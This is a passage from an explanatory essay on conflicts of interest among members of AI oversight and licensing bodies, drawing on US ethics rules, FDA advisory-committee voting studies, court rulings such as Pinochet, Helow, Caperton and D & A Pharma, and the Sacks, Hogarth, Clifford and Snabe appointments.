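An official who wants to own AI shares without tracking their price can buy a diversified mutual fund, which is exempt at any value. Funds that concentrate on one industry are exempt up to $50,000. An agency can also go beyond section 208 and ban certain shares altogether. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, bars some of its staff from owning any stock in commercial banks. An AI licensing board could spare its members from calculating limits by adopting the same rule for AI companies.

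### Waivers, and the case of David Sacks

An official who is over the limit and doesn't want to sell can ask for a waiver. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report on the Food and Drug Administration by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, sets out the two legal tests. An agency may waive a conflict if the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, it may instead find that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, so an indispensable expert could get a waiver even for a holding that fails the first test.

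In January 2025 the FDA relied on both arguments for a member of a committee considering an injection for leg pain. The member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA decided it needed the member's expertise, and noted that the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. This measure favours the rich, because 5% of a $200 million portfolio is $10 million, compared with $50,000 for a $1 million portfolio.

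The best-known waivers in AI policy went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump named White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks served unpaid as a special government employee and kept working in private industry. He received two waivers in March 2025, according to the press investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The waivers stated that he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his government service, which is the first of the two legal tests.

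Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, including at least $85 million of his own, according to Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. His crypto waiver, which The Lever quoted, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Under that wording, Sacks could work on rules for the industry, but he would still have needed to recuse himself from a case about a named company in which he held a stake.

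Critics thought this far too generous. Sacks still had hundreds of technology investments, and The Public's Radio reported that critics accused the White House of giving him "carte blanche" to shape policy. The Lever pointed out that Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the crypto waiver. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, senators complained that the public couldn't check the waiver's factual claims because Sacks's financial disclosure form had not been released.

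One defence of the waivers is that Sacks had sold most of the relevant assets to do an unpaid job, and that Congress created the category of special government employee for people who keep outside careers. It would be hard to recruit an active investor on any other terms. But the White House counsel, who works for the president, decided that the remaining interests were too small to matter. A small stake in a young AI company can also grow large while its owner is in office, and courts can find a disqualifying interest without a guaranteed payment, as they did with the *Gibson* board.

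The matter ended without a ruling on the investments. In September 2025, Senator Warren's office published a letter asking Sacks whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit. He later said he was no longer a special government employee, and his formal role ended with that status, according to AI Directory.

### Ian Hogarth's divestments

In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four of his investments that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three, along with a holding in Faculty, an AI company that the department considered out of scope. He kept his Stability AI shares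 but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

An official who has to divest may need months to sell private shares, and could profit in that time from decisions made in office. The department therefore fixed the price of Hogarth's shares at their value when he became chair, so that he gained nothing from later events. Anthropic's value has risen since 2023, which made this condition expensive for him.

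Hogarth also agreed to stand aside from purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on non-public information from the institute. He remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope.

The arrangement still depends on which investments the department considers relevant. Hogarth kept other investments that officials had decided were unrelated to the institute's work, and the register doesn't give their names or values. The same is true of his wife's investments. An outsider can learn more from the register about Hogarth than the senators could about Sacks, but can't check whether officials classified the investments correctly. The correct classification could also change, because a company that has nothing to do with advanced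 AI one year may be building on it the next.

### Whether money changes votes

All these rules assume that a financial interest can distort a person's judgement. The most direct evidence comes from the FDA's drug advisory committees, whose members declare their interests and then vote on the record, often on a yes-or-no question about a single drug. The company that makes the drug is called the sponsor.

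*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug advisory committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict. Of the 76 meetings with a vote suited to the analysis, only 23 had both a split vote and a voter with a conflict. At those 23, people with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one at the same meeting.

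Lurie and colleagues found that members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, even though their financial interest lay in opposing it. A simulation in which these members voted like their unconflicted colleagues predicted about 30 favourable votes, but they actually cast 36. The study found no clear effect for ties to the sponsor, but it had data from only 11 meetings, too few to rule one out. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to the industry. If so, some of the apparent influence of money comes from attitudes that members held before they had financial ties.

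Pham-Kanter had a far larger sample. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a vote for the sponsor among members with a given tie to the odds among members with no ties:

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of a favourable vote if members without ties are at 50% |
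|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | About 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | About 54%, not distinguishable from 50% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | About 83% |

The last column is an illustrative conversion, but it is close to the percentages that the same researcher, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, gave at a conference. According to AJMC, Kanter said that the chance of a favourable vote rose by about 10 percentage points with any financial tie to the sponsor, and from 50% to 85% with a seat on the sponsor's advisory board or an ownership stake. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) also reports that members who owned a stake only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who had taken speaking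 fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members without ties.

On these figures, an AI expert who has consulted for five companies is less of a concern than one who sits on the advisory board of the company now applying for a licence. That does not mean that conflicting payments cancel out, or that a candidate could offset her interest in one AI company by buying shares in another. Experts whom several competing firms want to hire may know more than those who work with only one, or be less loyal to a particular product.

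The advisory-board result has a similar weakness. A company chooses its own advisers and has good reason to choose people who already think well of its drugs. Resigning from the advisory board and returning the fees would remove such a member's conflict, but might not change their vote.

The data may also make the FDA's committees look more honest than they are, or understate the influence of money. The FDA keeps members with serious conflicts out of meetings, so researchers have no votes from them to study. *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (Lurie, 2024) compares studying only the members who received waivers to judging a sieve by what slips through it. For the two committees that review opioids, GAO counted 15 recusals and one waiver in 496 invitations between 2018 and 2025. Some members may have chosen to recuse themselves, but the imbalance fits Lurie's point.

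Later research has not settled whether financial ties affect committee members' votes. Lurie and other researchers studied meetings from 2008 to 2014 and found no association between votes and ties that created only an appearance of bias, though Lurie told the FDA that the study had limited statistical power. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence about members. The evidence about public speakers at the meetings was much more consistent. Those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of speaking in a drug's favour.

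Money can also reach a member through an organisation. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of meetings from 2013 to 2022, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group with drug-company funding. At 11% of meetings, the sponsor itself was among the funders. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes, but it suggests that a disclosure form that covers only a member's own income and shares would miss many such ties.

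### What happens when members with conflicts are gone

A small bias in individual votes need not change a committee's decision. Lurie and colleagues recalculated the votes at 43 meetings, excluding those cast by people with conflicts of interest. Support for the drug fell at 31 meetings, rose at eight and stayed the same at four, but no result changed from favourable to unfavourable or vice versa.

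Those votes did change the outcome of other meetings. In 2005 a committee reviewed the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, against 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This meeting fell outside the period that Lurie and colleagues studied. More recently, an FDA cancer committee reconsidered several uses of three immunotherapies. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reported that one of the committee's six decisions would have been different without the members who had waivers.

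Subtracting votes in this way doesn't account for what members say before they vote. A respected member with a conflict may persuade three colleagues who have none, and their votes stay in the recalculated total. The subtraction also leaves out the vote of whoever would have replaced the conflicted member.

In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant, which came close to a real test of excluding experts with conflicts. It removed the cap in 2012. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that the cap effectively excluded members with conflicts, and that the committees' average expertise then dropped sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval. Members who had conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to support a drug, but those who had conflicts under a broader definition were less likely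 to. The study also found that expertise predicted votes better than financial conflicts did.

A panel without conflicts of interest won't necessarily be tougher on industry, because companies tend to hire experts, and experts may be harder to impress than newcomers. *Experts and Financial Ties* (Camara and Kyle, 2016) therefore uses a statistical model to separate members' skill from their bias. If skill and bias go together, simply comparing members with and without ties doesn't show how much of the difference between them is due to money.

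How much expertise a body must give up to avoid conflicts of interest depends on the field. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept conflicts to 20% of appearances or fewer, and took this as a sign that committees largely free of conflicts were possible. An AI body might struggle to keep conflicts that low, because medicine has many more specialists than advanced AI does, and many of them work in hospitals and universities that don't make drugs. None of the voting studies measured which committee decisions were correct, so they can't show whether the FDA's loss of expertise after 2007 led to worse drug decisions.

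## Employers, family and former colleagues

Rules about shareholdings don't cover ties through past jobs, friendships or family. If the candidate for the licensing board sells her shares in her old company, she will no longer gain or lose money from its licence application. But she spent six years there, and the people presenting the application may include the manager who hired her and colleagues she has dinner with. Her husband still works for a rival.

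### Influence without payment

A relational tie can distort her judgement in several ways, even if nobody pays her anything while she is on the board.

Loyalty is the most familiar way that former colleagues can bias a member of an oversight body. After six years on one team, she may read an ambiguous safety test the way that team would, without noticing. Gratitude for a particular favour, such as a first research job, can also influence her, even if the person who did the favour asks for nothing in return.

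A member may also hope for a future job at a company the body oversees. Even if the company has paid her nothing and never makes an offer, a member whose term ends next year knows which firms hire people like her and that they will remember how she voted.

Inside information can do harm even if a board member who used to work at an AI company has perfect judgement. She knows where her old company's models were weak when she left, but not where its competitors' models were. On the board, she will read those competitors' confidential test results, which her former colleagues would want to see.

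These ties can also bias a member against the company. If a researcher resigned because she thought her employer was reckless, the company might reasonably doubt that she would judge its application fairly.

### The American rule, step by step

Section 208, the criminal statute on financial interests, doesn't reach a former employer or an adult child. A separate regulation does, section 2635.502 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which appears with examples in the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025). An official works through it roughly as follows:

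1. Does the matter involve specific parties? A licence, a contract or a grant does. General rulemaking does not, as *How to Be Impartial in Performing Official Duties*, a guide for federal employees, explains.
2. Does the official have a "covered relationship" with a party or its representative? The list includes members of the household, close relatives, anyone the official has worked for in the past year, and the employer of a spouse, parent or child. It also includes business partners and organisations in which the official is active. Separately, the official must consider any effect on the finances of someone in the household.
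3. Would a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts question the official's impartiality? The official answers first, but the agency's ethics staff can overrule the answer.
4. If so, does the government's interest in having this official take part outweigh the concern? The agency can consider how close the relationship is, how much discretion the official has, how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else.
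5. If the agency doesn't authorise the official to take part, the official must stand aside. For a former employer, this lasts until one year after the official resigned from the old job.

The official's reputation for honesty is irrelevant throughout. An official who gets authorisation can't later withdraw on the same ground.

Much depends on the third step. In one example, a defence official tests aircraft electronics, and the official's adult child takes a job in the manufacturer's human resources department. The relationship is on the list, but the official may conclude that nobody would reasonably worry, because the child's work has nothing to do with the electronics. In another, an official tests a jet engine, and a lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. Friendship is not on the list, but a catch-all clause lets the official treat it as a reason to stand aside. Officials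 overseeing AI would use that clause often, because people in the field move between a few companies and a former manager may now run a competitor's safety team.

A second rule, section 2635.503, concerns parting gifts (the current version is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code). An official who receives a "covered payment" from a former employer must stay out of that employer's cases for two years after receiving it. A covered payment is anything worth more than $10,000 that the employer decided to give, outside its usual arrangements for people who leave, after learning that the person might join the government.

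Ordinary severance pay therefore doesn't count, however large it is. In the regulation's example, a small company's vice president who is leaving to become an ambassador receives the standard severance plus an extra $50,000 from the board as a thank-you. Only the $50,000 triggers the rule. At an AI company, the gift might be stock that a departing researcher would normally forfeit but is allowed to keep. The two-year rule would not apply if a written policy let everyone who left keep their stock on the same terms.

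### Eight months after leaving

Suppose the licensing board is a federal agency, and the candidate left her company eight months before taking her seat and has sold her shares. Her husband earns a fixed salary at the rival firm and owns no stock in it, so section 208 is unlikely to apply.

| Matter | She left on ordinary terms | She received a covered payment on her last day |
|---|---|---|
| Her old company's licence application | Probably stand aside for four more months, unless the agency authorises her | Stand aside for 16 more months, unless the head of the agency waives the rule |
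| Her husband's employer's application | Stand aside while he works there if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless authorised | Same |
| An application from a firm where her former manager now works | Not on the list, but the catch-all clause may apply | Same |
| A rule for all developers of advanced models | May take part | May take part |

The regulation gives the example of someone who joins the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, when her last employer is under investigation for insider trading. The agency may be unable to justify putting her on the investigation, but might authorise her to work on a routine filing by the same firm. A first licence for a powerful new AI model seems closer to the investigation, and the renewal of an old licence closer to the filing.

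Four months is short enough that, if the board took six months to decide on the application, she could apparently join for the last two, including the vote.

The bottom row of the table shows a bigger gap. A general rule could be worth far more to her old company than any single licence, and neither regulation would stop her from drafting one in her first week. Treating general rules differently from decisions about named parties makes sense for workplace safety laws that cover every employer in the country. It is harder to defend when a rule applies only to developers of the most advanced models, because there may be only half a dozen of them and she would know which companies they are.

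Federal rules are stricter about an official's next employer than about the last one. A Food and Drug Administration employee who is developing a regulation on drug research must stop working on it after starting job talks with a drug company, even though the regulation applies to the whole industry. The restriction can start before negotiations do. If a contractor's manager asks a government auditor whether she might like a job, the auditor begins "seeking employment" if she asks what the work would involve, but not if she says she won't discuss jobs with anyone until she leaves the government.

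These rules depend on contact between the official and the company, so a board member who votes with a future job in mind but never contacts the company doesn't break them.

### A refusal overturned without proof of bias

A court may also have to decide what happens to a decision if someone with a conflict of interest helped to make it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, did so on 14 March 2024 in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (Case C-291/22 P), the drug-company case that ICCL cited when it argued for a stricter AI panel.

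D&A Pharma applied for permission to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. A committee of the European Medicines Agency gave an unfavourable opinion in October 2019, and the company asked it to reconsider. The committee consulted a group of experts and gave another unfavourable opinion in April 2020. The European Commission refused the application that July.

The company objected to two of the experts, whom the judgment calls Expert A and Expert B. Expert A was a consultant to two other drug companies, Lundbeck and Janssen. The agency's policy counted consultancy as an interest, paid or unpaid. Expert B was the principal investigator in the European trial of AD 04, Adial Pharmaceuticals' drug candidate, which was another treatment for alcohol dependence.

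A lower court dismissed the complaint in 2022. It pointed out that D&A Pharma had no evidence that either expert had said anything biased, that the group had reached its opinion collectively, and that neither expert had led it. It also held that the two drugs didn't compete, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop.

The Court of Justice disagreed on every point. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to impartial treatment by EU institutions, which must therefore offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt as to any bias". Requiring the company to prove bias would have made that right of little use, because the experts had deliberated in private and the company could not have found out what they said or whom they persuaded.

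The collective opinion didn't solve the problem, because any member of a small group can sway a private discussion, even without being in charge. The Court also thought the lower court had been too quick to decide that the drugs weren't rivals, since some patients might switch between them as their symptoms changed. The company behind Expert B's trial was likely to have a considerable commercial interest in seeing a rival of AD 04 refused, and that was enough for a legitimate doubt.

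*Court of Justice finds that scientific experts’ conflicts of interest meant refusal* reports that the Court quashed the Commission's refusal. The Court did not find that either expert was actually biased or that Hopveus worked.

The Court did accept that the agency needs the best available scientists, has wide discretion over its conflict rules, and may relax the demand for impartiality to some extent. But the agency may not let an expert with a current interest in a rival product take part without restriction "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

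The Court of Justice had also refused to uphold a much broader objection in June 2023. According to IEU Monitoring, a lower court had annulled a decision on a bone-marrow cancer drug made by Pharma Mar, partly because two of the experts worked at a university hospital. The Court of Justice set that ruling aside and sent the case back. This suggests that professors may not be disqualified merely because their universities release AI models.

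The duty of impartiality binds every EU institution, including the Commission when it relies on its AI panel. If a professor led a study sponsored by one AI company while helping the panel assess that company's main competitor, the professor would be in much the same position as Expert B. If the Commission then fined the competitor, the competitor could challenge the fine without knowing anything the professor had said. But both experts in the Hopveus case had current ties, so the judgment doesn't settle how to treat a job that ended eight months ago.

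### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Two disputes in 2026 involved people who combined a public post with a senior role in industry. One post was at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research and does not regulate. The other was the EU's envoy for industrial AI, who advises on how manufacturers can use the technology. Neither post was on an AI oversight body, but officials tried to manage both conflicts with safeguards that such a body might also use.

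Matt Clifford became ARIA's first chair in July 2022 and later wrote the government's AI action plan as an adviser to the prime minister, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament that officials had assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August. Under these, Clifford would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company would gain no advantage from information he had obtained at ARIA.

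Clifford announced the new job on 2 September. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he would be managing director for international affairs, leading Anthropic's work with governments outside North America and reporting to Tino Cuéllar, the former Anthropic trustee. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* that Anthropic said the role would not conflict with his work at ARIA.

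Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, disagreed. In her letter of 4 September, she asked whether any conflict was too big for recusal, and called this conflict "clear" because much of the research that ARIA funds concerns AI or uses it. She also asked what assessment the government had made before letting him keep the post, how it had safeguarded confidence in ARIA's independence, and what would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information, even by accident.

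Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah called the resignation the right decision but said that "important questions remain" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

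At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor. The safeguards for those two months were wider than the August summary suggests. McDonald told Onwurah on 18 September that:

- Clifford should stand aside from anything that could shape the wider AI sector in a way that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit
- ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic
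- Clifford should not use the chair, or appear to use it, to help Anthropic's fundraising or public profile
- he should report any public position of Anthropic's that might conflict with his duties at ARIA
- ARIA should tell the department every fortnight how it had used these measures

McDonald also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's conflict procedures. He did not answer Onwurah's question about whether a conflict could be too great for recusal to resolve.

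The department had more than a month to consider the problem before the announcement, but its solution lasted only five days afterwards. Its safeguards dealt reasonably well with inside information and with decisions about Anthropic itself. They could do little about loyalty, because Clifford's new job was to advance Anthropic's relations with governments, including the one that had appointed him.

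### Jim Hagemann Snabe and the European Commission

Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, became the EU's special envoy for industrial AI in early June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* describes him as an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027. The Commission said it had checked for conflicts of interest before appointing him, and that expertise as deep as his wasn't readily available among its own staff.

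Snabe agreed to suspend his participation in several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, for the duration, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). The Commission also mentioned safeguards for when he returns to industry, but gave no details when journalists asked about conflicts. He did not have to give up the chair of Siemens. Cuomo (2026) reported that he would only scale back his duties there and attend fewer board meetings.

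Haeck reported that Siemens had just helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules. A Green member of the European Parliament complained that a company that had lobbied against the rules would now help decide how Europe used AI. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that forty-one centre-left members also questioned the appointment.

On 10 June four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke Snabe's appointment as AI Envoy. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), quotes the rules on special advisers, which require commissioners to ensure that "there is no conflict of interest" between an adviser's duties and outside activities. The groups argued that Snabe's conflict "cannot be mitigated".

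Three months later, on 10 September, the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry. One of the groups welcomed it as an inquiry into the appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). But according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026), the Ombudsman's immediate request was only that the Commission correct its failure to answer the groups' letter.

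The Commission's choice of which ties to suspend is odd. Siemens makes industrial equipment and had campaigned on AI rules, so it probably has more to gain or lose from the envoy's recommendations than C3.ai does. As its chairman, he is just as responsible for Siemens's success even if he attends fewer meetings. This tie would matter less if the Commission had appointed him as a representative of industry, but it claimed that he had no conflict of interest.

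### Ties to a state

Members can also be beholden to the government that nominated them. When the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, by 117 votes to two, Ukraine abstained. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a potential conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. The United States voted against the panel because it thought the UN was exceeding its mandate.

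Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so the expert Russia nominated does not formally speak for it. Nomination by a government is weak evidence of loyalty to it. A government post, a salary that officials could stop, or instructions from a ministry would be better evidence. Ukraine, which Russia invaded in 2022, had its own reasons to object, and under the British reasonable-observer test a complainant's fears need support from the facts.

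A state can also use fear, which companies can rarely do to the same degree. Some governments can imprison a panel member or put pressure on relatives at home, whereas an AI company can decline to hire the member. An expert who fears such a government might soften a finding about state surveillance without feeling any loyalty to it.

An oversight body can't exclude everyone with a tie to a state, since nearly everyone is a citizen of one and many professors work for public universities. The UN's limit of two members per nationality reduces how much of the panel one government could influence, but it doesn't protect any individual member from that influence. A body could reasonably exclude serving officials and ask other members to stand aside when it assesses a system that their government built or uses.

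### How far back to look

A look-back period sets how long a past tie counts. The American rule uses one year, or two after a covered payment. The EU panel's form covers the past five years, but declaring a tie on it doesn't bar anyone.

One argument for a fixed period is that inside information goes out of date. British officials applied this reasoning to a move from government to industry when the former prime minister Rishi Sunak wanted to advise Anthropic. According to *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, 14 months had passed since he last had access to government information, and AI had been changing rapidly, so what he knew was probably less current, though it was hard to show that all of it was obsolete. Loyalty presumably fades too, as old colleagues leave and projects end, but the FDA voting studies counted financial ties, so they can't show how quickly loyalty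 fades.

But technical knowledge also goes out of date. If the candidate's inside information and her useful expertise both lose half their value each year, she has a quarter of each left after two years, which makes her a safer board member but a much less helpful one. Waiting is worthwhile only if the tie fades faster than the expertise. That may be true of general skills, such as designing a test that a model can't game, which should last longer than knowledge of which tests her old company's model failed. It probably isn't true of familiarity with the newest training methods.

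How much the board loses also depends on what the period applies to. If the board decides 20 applications in her first two years, four of them from her old company, a two-year bar on the seat would deprive it of her help with all 20, whereas a two-year recusal from her old company's cases would deprive it of her help with only those four. Although those are the cases she knows most about, a two-year recusal seems a reasonable way to keep someone with recent experience, particularly if it also covers rules that affect only a few companies. The American one-year period is harder to justify for a licensing board, because eight months of it would have passed before she started.

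A look-back period of any length doesn't address her husband's job, which is a current tie for as long as he keeps it, or the job she may want next. Members of the EU panel serve two-year terms, so some may be thinking about future work almost as soon as they begin. A waiting period after they leave would address that more directly than a longer one before they join.

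## Donors, grants and membership of a cause

Suppose the candidate for the licensing board signed the letter calling for a halt to AI development and also joined the group that circulated it. Since she left her old company, a foundation that shares the group's aims has paid for her research. Neither tie gives her a stake in a company's share price or a reason to favour a former employer, but any AI company applying for a licence would object to both. These ties fall somewhere between financial interests and opinions, and courts have had to decide when such ties are strong enough to disqualify a judge from a case.

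### Lord Hoffmann and Amnesty International

Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, was in Britain in October 1998 when magistrates issued warrants for his arrest at Spain's request. He argued that a former head of state was immune from prosecution for what he had done in office. On 25 November the House of Lords ruled against him by three votes to two. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, had taken part in the appeal with permission, and its barristers had argued that he had no immunity.

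Lord Hoffmann, one of the three judges in the majority, was the unpaid chairman of Amnesty International Charity Limited, which carried out the charitable part of Amnesty's work. Pinochet's lawyers learned of this only after the ruling, first from an anonymous telephone call and then from Amnesty's own solicitors. They did not allege that he was actually biased. A new House of Lords panel set the ruling aside in December and gave its reasons in *In re Pinochet* (1999), usually called *Pinochet No 2*.

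Until then, only a financial or property interest had disqualified an English judge automatically, without any inquiry into how the situation would look to an observer. Lord Browne-Wilkinson extended the rule by applying the principle behind the *Dimes* canal case, that nobody may judge their own cause. Nobody stood to make money from Pinochet's extradition, but the prosecution and Amnesty wanted a trial, and a judge who was promoting that aim alongside one of the parties was judging his own cause as much as a judge who owned shares in a party. Hoffmann's company was legally separate from Amnesty, but that made no difference because the two belonged to one movement.

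Browne-Wilkinson wanted to keep the new rule narrow. He listed three critical elements: Amnesty was a party to the appeal, it had joined to argue for a particular result, and Hoffmann was a director of a closely allied charity that shared Amnesty's aim. Judges could still hear cases involving charities they helped.

The judges decided they did not need to consider Hoffmann's weaker ties, such as his help with a fundraising campaign for a new Amnesty building. These would have been poor evidence of bias, since Lord Bingham, who had ruled in Pinochet's favour in the lower court, helped to organise the same campaign, and Pinochet's solicitors gave it £1,000. In March 1999 a new panel of seven judges again decided that Spain could seek Pinochet's extradition, though for far fewer of the alleged crimes.

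### Lady Cosgrove's association

Fatima Helow was a Palestinian who survived the 1982 massacre at Sabra and Shatila in Lebanon and later helped lawyers investigating it. The British authorities refused her asylum, and in 2004 a Scottish judge, Lady Cosgrove, turned down her request for a review.

Lady Cosgrove belonged to the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists. Helow's lawyers cited speeches by the association's leaders and articles in its quarterly magazine, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Jewish judge not biased in Arab asylum seeker ruling*. New Law Journal's *Judge "not biased" in Palestinian case* describes the association's stated views against Palestinian causes as extreme.

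The House of Lords rejected the complaint in 2008. Membership alone did not imply that Lady Cosgrove agreed with what others in the association had said or printed, and Lord Hope found little else connecting her with those views. A judge in this position may also state what she knew at the time. New Law Journal notes that a court need not take such a statement at face value, but that nobody may cross-examine her on it.

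An ordinary member of an organisation can judge a dispute that its leaders have opinions about, but probably not one in which the organisation has taken a side before the court. In the Pinochet judgment, Browne-Wilkinson said that Hoffmann would have been automatically disqualified even if he had only been an ordinary member of Amnesty, which was arguing in the case. *Helow* can be reconciled with this remark because Lady Cosgrove's association had nothing to do with Helow's case.

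### Don Blankenship's $3 million

A tie can also arise from how someone got the job. In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered A.T. Massey Coal to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and several mining businesses. Before the company appealed, its chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin unseat a judge in an election for the state's supreme court. This was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent together, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co* (2009). Only $1,000 of Blankenship's money went directly to Benjamin's campaign, according to Mondaq (2009). Most of the rest, $2.5 million, went to a political organisation trying to defeat the sitting judge.

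Benjamin won, refused to step aside, and voted in a 3–2 majority to overturn the verdict against Massey. The court agreed to rehear the case after photographs emerged of another judge in the majority on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera. That judge withdrew from the rehearing but Benjamin stayed on, and Massey won 3–2 again.

In June 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Benjamin's participation had violated the Constitution. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion found a serious risk of bias when someone with a personal stake in a pending or imminent case has a "significant and disproportionate influence" in placing the judge on it (excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Company, Inc*, 2013). Under this test, courts consider how large the contribution was relative to everyone else's and its apparent effect on the election. Caperton didn't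 have to prove that Blankenship and Benjamin had made a deal, or that the money alone had won the seat.

Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, disputed the facts, noting that a group with large contributions from plaintiffs' lawyers had spent about $2 million on the other side, that nearly every major newspaper in the state had endorsed Benjamin, and that Benjamin had won by seven points. He also objected more generally that a "probability of bias" has no natural limit, since friendships, old jobs, club memberships and past speeches could all create one. He expected many baseless accusations to follow, and to harm public confidence more than the occasional judge who wrongly stays on a case. The majority answered that Blankenship's spending was exceptional. That answer is less reassuring for AI bodies, because an outsider can measure a share of campaign spending but would find it hard to measure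 a donor's influence over an appointment.

### A campaigner and a lobbyist on the licensing board

Now suppose that the licensing board is deciding whether a company may release a new model. The candidate belongs to the group behind the letter, which wants the board to refuse. Another member of the board belongs to an industry association, which wants it to agree. If the board applied the two British cases to them, the result would depend on their roles and on whether their organisations took part:

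| Member's role in the organisation | Organisation takes no part in the case | Organisation argues for or against the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | May sit, as in *Helow* | Probably disqualified, on Browne-Wilkinson's remark about Amnesty |
| Unpaid director | Depends on what an informed observer would make of the member's work for it | Automatically disqualified, as in Pinochet No 2 |

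The campaigner and the lobbyist get the same result in the table, and a board that barred the campaigner but seated the lobbyist in the same circumstances would need a very good explanation. In practice, the rules on financial interests would probably apply to the lobbyist before the question of membership arose, because companies usually join industry associations as companies and send someone on their payroll.

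An unpaid officer of an industry association with no such job is harder to classify. Lord Goff, who agreed with Browne-Wilkinson in the Pinochet case, thought a purely non-financial interest of this kind was conceivable only where the organisation was a charity. Browne-Wilkinson's broader wording covers a judge who is "promoting the same causes in the same organisation as is a party", which applies equally to an industry association.

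These rules suit adjudication, where it is clear who the parties are. When the board consults on a general rule, hundreds of organisations may comment. If commenting made an organisation a party, any board member who belonged to a large professional society could not help write the rule.

*Caperton* would apply to either member if the organisation had put them on the board. A letter from the campaign group recommending the candidate would not be enough. But an objection would be strong if a company with a pending licence application had paid for most of the lobbying that got its preferred expert appointed.

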